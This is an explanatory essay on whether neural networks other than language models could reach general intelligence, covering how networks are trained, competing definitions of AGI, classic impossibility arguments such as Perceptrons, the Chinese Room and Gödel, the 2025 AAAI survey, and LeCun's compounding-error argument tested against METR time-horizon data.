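# Whether neural networks, beyond language models, can lead to general intelligence

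## Neural networks, language models and general intelligence

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the outputs are accurate enough, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Neural networks recognise speech, predict the shapes of proteins and steer robots. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that write prose and computer code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers dispute whether neural networks can achieve it. Some expect language models to be enough if they are developed further. Others think that language models cannot lead to AGI but that other neural networks could. Some think that any neural network would need help from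 a program that follows explicit rules, and others that no computer program can achieve AGI at all.

### Units, layers and training

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which is to say one whose graph is not a straight line. A very common choice replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums as they are. Take a unit with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25. The sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. If the second weight were −1 instead, the sum would be −0.5 and the output 0. (Most units also add a constant, which this example sets to zero.)

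A layer is a row of units that receive the same inputs. Its outputs are the inputs of the next layer, and a network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from. Without the bend in the function, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose the right answer for inputs 3 and 2 is 2, and the loss is the squared difference between answer and output, here (2 − 1)² = 1. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The two slopes here are −6 and −4. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.56 and −0.21, the output rises to 1.26, and the loss falls to about 0.55. A few more rounds bring the output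 close to 2. Large networks learn by the same principle, but the loss is averaged over many examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for billions of weights in one backward pass through the layers.

This procedure is not specific to language, and neural networks were widely used well before chatbots. A contributor to an American Academy of Arts & Sciences publication recalls a time when practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used one. Image recognition followed in 2013 with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture. The contributor credits automatic braking systems developed from these networks with a 40 percent drop in frontal collisions in Europe.

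The idea of storing what a network has learned in adjustable weights goes back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1958. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) regards this as a mistake and proposes a network that learns by switching whole connections on. This is one person's design, and nearly all the evidence on networks and intelligence concerns networks with adjustable weights.

### How a language model is made

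An LLM starts as a neural network with random weights, which is then trained on a very large body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network's first training task is to predict the next one. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Paris" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Over trillions of tokens, gradient descent favours whatever helps prediction, including spelling, grammar, facts about France, and the steps of an argument whose conclusion is the next sentence.

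After this stage, the model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, because the web contains many lists of them. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good replies and keeps the next-token loss. Reinforcement learning then changes the objective from predicting the next token to earning a high score. The model writes its own attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second network trained to imitate people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or code passes its tests. With an automatic check, the model is no longer limited to imitating solutions that people wrote down.

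The common description of an LLM as a next-word predictor is therefore true of the first stage of training and of how the finished model generates text, one token at a time. But it leaves out a part of training that has become very important.

### Architecture, objective and data

The term "LLM" covers three separate choices. The architecture is nearly always a transformer, a design from 2017 in which each position in a sequence draws information from the other positions in proportion to their computed relevance. The training objective is at first next-token prediction, and the data are text. An engineer can change any one of these more or less independently of the others.

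VideoGPT, from 2021, differs from an LLM in its data. It compresses video clips into sequences of discrete codes and trains a transformer to predict the next code, much as an LLM predicts the next token. Mamba, from 2023, still learns next-token prediction on text but changes the architecture. It carries a running summary of fixed size through the sequence instead of looking back at every earlier position. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the objective with R1-Zero, a transformer already trained on text that it trained further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, with no instruction tuning in between. This also changed the data to some extent, because the model learned from text it had written itself. Objective and data also change together when a transformer learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of a missing part rather than the part itself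 (joint-embedding prediction).

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who left the technology company Meta to co-found AMI Labs, is perhaps the best-known critic of LLMs. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he grants that they pass the bar exam and write code but calls them "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as industrial video. His criticism concerns what the models learned from, and perhaps how they learned, but taken alone it is not an argument against transformers, let alone neural networks in general.

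### What counts as general intelligence

In the same talk LeCun pointed to the absence of domestic robots, and his contrast makes a useful test case. Imagine a system that excels at mathematics and cannot load a dishwasher. Is it generally intelligent? (The case is a stipulation. Networks are not shut out of housework: Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that its system learned to turn a sock inside-out from about eight hours of data, and that another of its robots can use a key. These are the company's own demonstrations of tasks it trained for.)

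The answer depends on the definition, and there are many. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a paper of 2026, counts one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter among the closest to a consensus. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

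Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum, in keeping with Occam's razor. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

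Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine. Its score is very low because it does well in only one rather complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which action worked after which observation would score higher. By the same reasoning, skill at mathematics alone adds little to the mathematical system's score, and failing with the dishwasher lowers it little, since a kitchen presumably takes a long program to describe. Its score would depend on how quickly it exploits simple regularities in environments it has never met. Nobody can compute the exact score, because K is not computable, and Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a practical test. The scale also has no threshold for general intelligence, and they even wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

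François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, also starts from chess. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, which is evidence of a broader ability to learn, but a chess program may not have acquired its skill that way. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is learning unfamiliar skills. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, allowing for what was built into it, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks lie from the old. On this view, the mathematical results are uninformative unless we know how much practice they took, and the failure at the dishwasher is uninformative too. Learning to load a dishwasher in an afternoon would be impressive, but reaching the same level of skill through ten thousand hours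 of demonstrations would not. Chollet based ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, on this idea. Loading dishwashers in unfamiliar kitchens would still not reach the top of his scale. He classes a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen under "broad" generalization, and reserves "extreme" generalization for systems that handle entirely new kinds of task.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological framework behind most modern IQ tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning on novel problems, 4 for visual processing, and zero for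 storing new long-term memories. Newer models would need to be scored separately.

Excellence in mathematics therefore counts for at most a tenth of the total. Loading the dishwasher counts for nothing, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure cognitive abilities and deliberately exclude motor skills. A system could score 100 percent and still be unable to put a plate in a rack, although it would have to pass tests of spatial reasoning and planning that are relevant to the task. The total also depends on the type of average used. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies the type of average for this reason. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking the root, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 percent to zero because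 one of its scores is zero.

Companies and forecasters tend to define general intelligence in economic terms. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, though heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. The charter's definition counts physical work such as cleaning, nursing, building and cooking. Whether a system without usable hands could still meet it depends on how much of the economy's work it could do without them, and on what "most" means. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also criticize the vagueness of "most" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by LLMs and checked by its human authors. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which two demanding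 definitions produced very different median dates, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different objection to economic definitions, that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars but is not intelligent. This counts against a profit threshold, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, but hardly against the charter's definition, since an iPhone does not outperform people at their jobs.

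In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a comparable exercise on a real claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under the psychometric definition and Chollet's. It remained undecided under the economic definition because data were lacking on whether the systems replace workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts carry limited weight. It is hard to dispute that they differ, though, because the definitions measure different things.

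LeCun would drop the word "general". "There is no such thing as general intelligence", he said on a podcast in December 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He holds that the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which only looks general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". LeCun and three co-authors then argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people are good at what evolution needed them to be good at and cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player but is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable,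 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that real brains can do only a small fraction of the possible tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people are good at only a sliver of possible tasks, and Chollet made a similar point in 2019. He noted that people easily find near-optimal short routes through a modest number of points on a map, while they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route. But Carlsen is an odd example of human narrowness, because he learned chess even though evolution did not prepare anyone for it. If "general" means only "about as broad as people", LeCun's objection is mostly to the label, and the goal is unchanged. The proposal with practical consequences is to replace AGI with a standard based on how fast a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. This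 puts Goldfeder and colleagues much closer to Chollet than to anyone who counts finished skills.

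## How a claim about language models differs from a claim about neural networks

Whether machines can reach general intelligence depends on the definition in use, and just as much on which machines the speaker has in mind. People who deny it make at least six different claims. From the narrowest set of systems to the widest, they are:

1. Text-only models cannot. This covers neural networks that have learned from text and nothing else.
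2. Large language models cannot. This adds models that learned to predict text first and then also learned from images, sound or trial and error.
3. Transformers cannot. This adds transformers that never were language models, such as VideoGPT and many robot controllers.
4. Deep learning cannot. This adds every other many-layered network that learns by gradient descent, convolutional networks included.
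5. Neural networks cannot. This adds networks that find their weights in some other way, for example by copying the best of many random variants.
6. No computer program can. This adds logic engines, ordinary code, hybrids of code and network, and programs that nobody has written yet.

A proof that no program can reach general intelligence would also apply to neural networks and language models, because they are programs. A proof about text-only models would apply only to those models, so someone who shows that such a model lacks an ability still needs a separate argument about a network that learns from video. A single LLM with general intelligence, however, would refute the claim that no LLM can reach it, along with every wider claim that covers LLMs.

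The list's one flaw is that it treats all LLMs as transformers. Mamba is an LLM with a different architecture, so a proof about transformers would not apply to it.

Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that no neural network can lead to general intelligence has to give at least the same chance to the claim that no LLM can, because LLMs are neural networks. A wider claim therefore needs a stronger argument and is easier to refute.

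In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence clearly shows it does. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top one requires revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans make. They do not require a system to master every task, since no person can, or to work as a brain does. Their evidence comes from the leading LLMs, so if they are right, the claim that LLMs cannot lead to general intelligence is false, and so are the same claims about deep learning, neural networks and programs. The claim about text-only models might survive, because the leading models learn from images too.

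But a counterexample works only under its proposer's definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage, one of the ten abilities they test. A critic who requires a pass in all ten can accept everything Chen and colleagues report about the models and still deny that any of them has general intelligence.

### Exclusive-or and the fate of the perceptron

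In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about one kind of neural network. Many readers took it as a judgment on all neural networks.

Rosenblatt's perceptron made its decision with a threshold unit. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ could compute it. The four possible pairs of inputs give four inequalities:

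- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. Therefore no choice of weights and threshold works, and more data or faster computers cannot change that.

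Two extra units between the inputs and the output, called hidden units, are enough to overcome this. Both inputs have weight 1 at each hidden unit. The first hidden unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and has a threshold of 0.5. For inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units give 1 and 0, the difference is 1, and the output is 1. For inputs 1 and 1, they give 1 and 1, the difference is 0, and the output is 0. For inputs 0 and 0, both hidden units and the output give 0.

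The claim that one unit cannot compute exclusive-or is too broad, because it holds only for a unit with one particular kind of output function. A unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, computes exclusive-or with both weights set to 1.

Minsky and Papert's perceptron is somewhat more complex than a single unit. It has a layer of fixed detectors connected to the points of a picture, and one threshold unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. For a picture of two points, this task is exclusive-or. They also proved that if each detector can be connected to only a limited number of points, the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece once the picture is large enough.

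Minsky and Papert's book had no comparable theorem about networks with more layers. They knew that such networks could compute exclusive-or, as had been known since the 1940s, but nobody had a generally accepted way to train the hidden units. They judged intuitively that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. This guess acquired some of the authority of their proof about the simpler design. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units to find useful features on their own.

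Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, disputed in 1996 the common account that the book ended work on neural networks for more than a decade. He argued that readers could have drawn several conclusions from the theorems. The official conclusion, that the whole approach had to be abandoned, owed much to the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own funding and authority. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers rewrote the history again. Work on networks never stopped entirely. Kunihiko Fukushima, for example, published the neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks, in 1980. It is therefore hard to say how much damage the book did on its own. The logical error is easier to identify, and it is an error regardless of how many people made it.

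### From some networks to all, and from all programs to networks

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, reviews three families of deep neural networks (systems that play games, systems that generate images, and assistants built on LLMs) and concludes that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. If this conclusion were a generalization from those three families, it would repeat the mistake of the readers of *Perceptrons*. Sublime does reason this way in one place, where he calls the existence of three separate categories "proof enough of the lack of general purpose", but it proves at most that engineers had built three specialized kinds of product.

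Most of his case is better argued. He claims that features shared by all deep networks keep them from general intelligence. If that were so, his conclusion would hold for every deep network, however few examples he discussed. But the premises this argument depends on are weaker than its logic.

Engineers can sometimes change the format of a network's inputs or outputs without training again from scratch, contrary to a premise of Sublime's argument. Sublime himself describes how engineers train an encoder, a network that compresses data into useful features, and then build it into a larger network. DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, is a clearer counterexample because its engineers kept the weights of a trained language model unchanged and trained only new layers that let the model take in images. Even a fixed format can allow broad learning, as people learn a great deal through a fixed set of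 senses.

Sublime also points out that gradient descent needs an objective with a slope, and that for many tasks nobody can write one down. This is a real difficulty, but one of his own examples shows a way around it. The outcome of a Go game has no slope, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human player by playing roughly 200 million games against itself, according to Sublime. Gradient descent needed a slope only for the network's predictions of good moves and likely winners, which vary smoothly with the weights.

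His last argument concerns self-improvement. He writes that, for a fixed design, the benefit of further training examples tends towards zero, so improvement slows down and eventually stops. He lists this as a known property of learning and does not derive it, and shrinking gains do not imply that improvement stops. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also tend towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Even if improvement does stop, he does not establish at what level. AlphaGo Zero presumably stopped improving at some point, but by then it was far beyond the best human players. At most, this is an argument against an endless explosion of intelligence, which is one of the things Sublime wants to rule out. It is a weak argument against a network reaching the human level.

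Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms at any scale. Bui draws on the Chinese Room and what Bui calls the Gödelian argument, among other things. Both arguments are about every computer program, so they are broader than the claim about neural networks they are meant to support.

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer has nothing the man lacks, since it also handles symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.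 The best-known objection is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics answer that the memorized system could understand Chinese even if the man does not.

That dispute is about understanding rather than ability, since Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. The room could meet a definition of general intelligence that counts only what a system can learn and do, and Searle could accept that without giving up his argument.

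The Gödelian argument is about ability. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has a true sentence that the rules cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true. Since a program that proves theorems is such a system, Lucas concluded that whatever program someone proposes as a model of the mathematician, the mathematician can do something it cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994.

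The argument's weak point is its assumption that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and it is doubtful that anyone could know this about a program complicated enough to imitate a mathematician. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so their own consistency can't be taken for granted.

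If the Chinese Room and Gödelian arguments are both sound, neural networks fall short because they are programs, but so do logic engines, hybrids, and any replacement for today's networks that runs on an ordinary computer. The inference from all programs to networks is valid, but it gives no reason to prefer one program to another. Bui does not simply endorse the two arguments, since one appendix offers a potential answer to the Chinese Room and another argues against the Gödelian argument. Bui's complaint that networks are static and cannot reorganize their own structure fits a conclusion about networks much better, though it needs evidence that intelligence requires such reorganization.

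### Scaling, help from other systems, and cost

Two people can talk about the same systems and still make different claims. Fortune (2025) quotes LeCun as telling AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" will not produce human-level AI. Scaling up means training the same kind of model with more data, more weights and more computing power. His prediction covers only that way of improving LLMs, so it could be true even if an LLM with a new kind of memory or training reached human level next year. By contrast, a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or with any choice of weights. LeCun also has deeper objections to LLMs, but those would have to be argued separately.

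The claim that neural networks alone cannot lead to general intelligence is also weaker than it sounds. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, IBM researcher Francesca Rossi gives the example of a language model that proposes an answer and a symbolic component that checks whether it makes logical sense. Someone who thinks AGI will look like this does not believe that networks are a dead end, and may well expect the network to provide most of the system's abilities.

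It is hard to say when a network is working alone. An assistant might answer a question about compound interest by writing a few lines of Python, which an ordinary interpreter then runs to do the calculation. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, who surveyed research on neurosymbolic AI up to mid-2026, call a system neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures take part directly in its learning or inference, so using an external tool is not enough by itself. The assistant may therefore not be a hybrid by their standard, but it is not quite a network on its own either, because it relies on the interpreter. If such an assistant reached general intelligence, defenders of networks and defenders of hybrids would probably both count it as support for their view.

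People also say "impossible" when they mean "impractical". The task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, which Minsky and Papert studied, shows the difference. With 100 inputs, one threshold unit cannot do the task, whatever its weights. A network with a layer of 100 hidden units can. The first hidden unit detects at least one 1, the second at least two, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their results. A third design, in which each hidden unit recognizes a single exact pattern, also works, but it needs a unit for every pattern with an odd number of 1s. There are 2⁹⁹ of those, or about 6 × 10²⁹, so nobody will ever build it.

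An argument that a network would need more examples than the world contains, or more computing time than anyone could pay for, is a claim about practical limits. It can be just as decisive in practice as an impossibility proof. But an impossibility proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, while this kind of argument covers only the designs and training methods whose data and computing needs it estimates, so it doesn't rule out a method that needs less.

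### What the AAAI survey found

These differences matter for the survey that critics of LLMs cite most often. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran it for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About 20 percent of the 475 respondents were students, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 percent gave a corporate research environment, and just over half came from North America. The report appeared in March 2025, so no respondent had seen GPT-5 or any later model.

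The famous result is that 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question did not mention language models, but much of the press coverage did. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a judgment about scaling up LLMs. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* referred to language models in the headline but "existing AI systems" in the text, and TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* did much the same.

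This inference is more defensible than it looks, because if scaling up every current approach is unlikely to work, then scaling up LLMs, which are one of those approaches, is also unlikely to work. But it misleadingly suggests that respondents singled out LLMs and had more faith in other networks, and the reported question gives no information about that. Brodsky's version, that most of those surveyed believe deep learning alone isn't enough, is riskier because it turns a doubt about scaling into a doubt about what all of deep learning can do on its own. Someone among the 76 percent could have answered "unlikely" because they expect the next breakthrough to be a new kind of neural network.

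Another question, closer to the dispute over networks and symbols, was what minimum share of symbolic AI techniques is needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said half or more, including 24.8 percent who said three-quarters or more, while 38.2 percent said a quarter or less. Only slightly over 55 percent of respondents, about 260 people, took the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8 percent are about 160 people, or a third of everyone surveyed. Some reports wrongly described them as a majority of all researchers. People who chose these questions may also care more about reasoning, and perhaps about symbolic methods, than the other respondents.

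It is also unclear what the respondents took "half" to refer to. In the compound-interest example, the symbolic share could be all of the arithmetic, a tiny part of the computing time, or nothing if the network gets the credit for writing the code. The answers show that many AI researchers in early 2025 expected symbolic methods to play a large part in reasoning, but they don't measure how large that part would be.

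A third figure, that 84 percent consider neural networks alone insufficient for AGI, has no clear source. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) attributes it to the same survey but gives neither the question nor the number of answers. *Skepticism of the LLM Only Path*, a web page, credits the figure to an article in *Nature*. Scientific American wrote that AAAI had asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough and that "the vast majority said no", which is consistent with the figure. The figure may come from the question about symbolic shares, since anyone who chose more than zero has in effect answered that networks alone are not enough. AAAI's summary combines the answers of zero and a quarter, so we cannot use it to check this. The 84 percent figure should not be used as evidence until someone produces the question.

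The survey also gives little support to the claim that no program can reach human-level intelligence. In its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, the AAAI panel wrote that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that perform at human level or beyond. This is the expert panel's judgement, not a poll result, and the panel did not specify what such agents would consist of.

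### Who claims what

The press often presents well-known researchers as simply for or against LLMs when their own words are about something else. For example, supporters of scaling like to quote *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Its lesson, as quoted in AI100 (2021), is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton's evidence came from games, speech recognition and computer vision. He was defending methods that improve with more computing power, including the search used by chess programs, which is not a neural network, over methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that all these successes had also needed a great deal of human ingenuity, but he wasn't arguing about language models either.

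Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent critic of LLMs but does not oppose neural networks as such. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need" and for systems that join networks to symbolic reasoning. Chollet, writing about the future of deep learning in 2017, similarly expected models that combine networks for pattern recognition with modules for search and formal reasoning.

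Hinton, by contrast, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after several more conceptual breakthroughs. He could therefore have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question about scaling without contradicting himself. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the widest claim. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no computer program can have general intelligence, because no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the human mind well enough to reproduce what it does.

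The heads of the laboratories tend to be more specific about dates than about designs. Fortune quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing in early 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI could come as early as 2026. They may have meant LLMs, since their companies build them, but neither man claimed in these statements that AGI would come from a text-only model, from scaling alone, or from a network without tools.

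| Who | Position in their own words or writings | Systems it covers | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun (2025) | Human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs" | LLMs | Not by scaling |
| Richard Sutton (2019) | General methods that use more computation win in the end | Search and learning of any kind | About which methods work best; no impossibility |
| Gary Marcus, in Belle and Marcus | Against "scaling is all you need", for neurosymbolic systems | Deep and large models | Not by scaling; networks as a part |
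| François Chollet (2017) | Future models will combine networks with search and formal reasoning | Deep learning | Networks as a part |
| Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022) | Machines "will never rule the world" | Every computer program | Impossible |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2020) | Deep learning will be able to do everything, after more breakthroughs | Deep learning | Possible, but not by scaling alone |
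| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (2025), in Fortune | Altman: systems that "start to point to AGI" are coming into view. Amodei: AGI could come "as early as 2026" | Not specified | Possible, and soon |

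## Arguments that count against language models only

Critics make four main arguments against LLMs that do not apply to every neural network. One is about the objective of predicting the next token, two are about training on text, and one is about weights that stop changing when training ends.

### Errors that compound

Each token that an LLM writes becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun argued in 2023 that this dooms long answers. His argument has three premises:

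- Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
- That probability is the same at every step, whatever came before.
- An answer that has left the set never returns to it.

An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, the formula that PPC Land reproduces from his slides.

| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% |
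| e = 0.001 | 90% | 37% |

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer comes out right about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training lowers the error rate, but halving it only doubles the length of a coherent answer, according to *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, which restates the argument before rejecting it.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet the assumptions. The assumption that errors are independent is the easier one to doubt. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the subjects people ask about and goes wrong in the first sentence on the rest. Its success rate is 60 percent at both 100 and 1,000 tokens.

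The assumption about recovery matters even more. Suppose an answer that has gone off track recovers with probability r at each step. After many steps, the chance of being off track settles at e/(e + r). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2 that is about 5 percent, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million. A critic can reply that web text rarely shows writers making and then correcting mistakes, so an LLM has little chance to learn to recover. *Contra LeCun* points out that this would be a fault of the data. Reinforcement learning supplies some of what is missing, because the model's own attempts contain mistakes and the attempts that recover from them earn higher scores.

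An external checker can also help a model recover from errors. A program inspects the answer every 100 tokens, and the model rewrites any faulty stretch until it passes. With e = 0.01 again, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the model generates about 2,700 tokens to produce 1,000 correct ones. This requires a checker that can judge an unfinished answer, which exists for formal proofs but not for, say, legal advice.

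Even if all three premises held, the argument would not be specific to LLMs, because it would also apply to VideoGPT, which generates video one code at a time. Nor would it cover diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and revise it in several rounds, or energy-based networks, which give a complete answer a single score. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes a trade-off in splitting an answer into tokens, which makes the answer's probability easy to compute but commits the model to generating one token at a time.

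### The test against METR's time horizons

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, has the most useful data on how AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. It gives software tasks to AI agents, which are mostly LLMs equipped with tools, and finds out how long human experts need for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

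Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. Success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the agent's half-life and also its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

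Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fits a constant failure rate much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With the same 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks.

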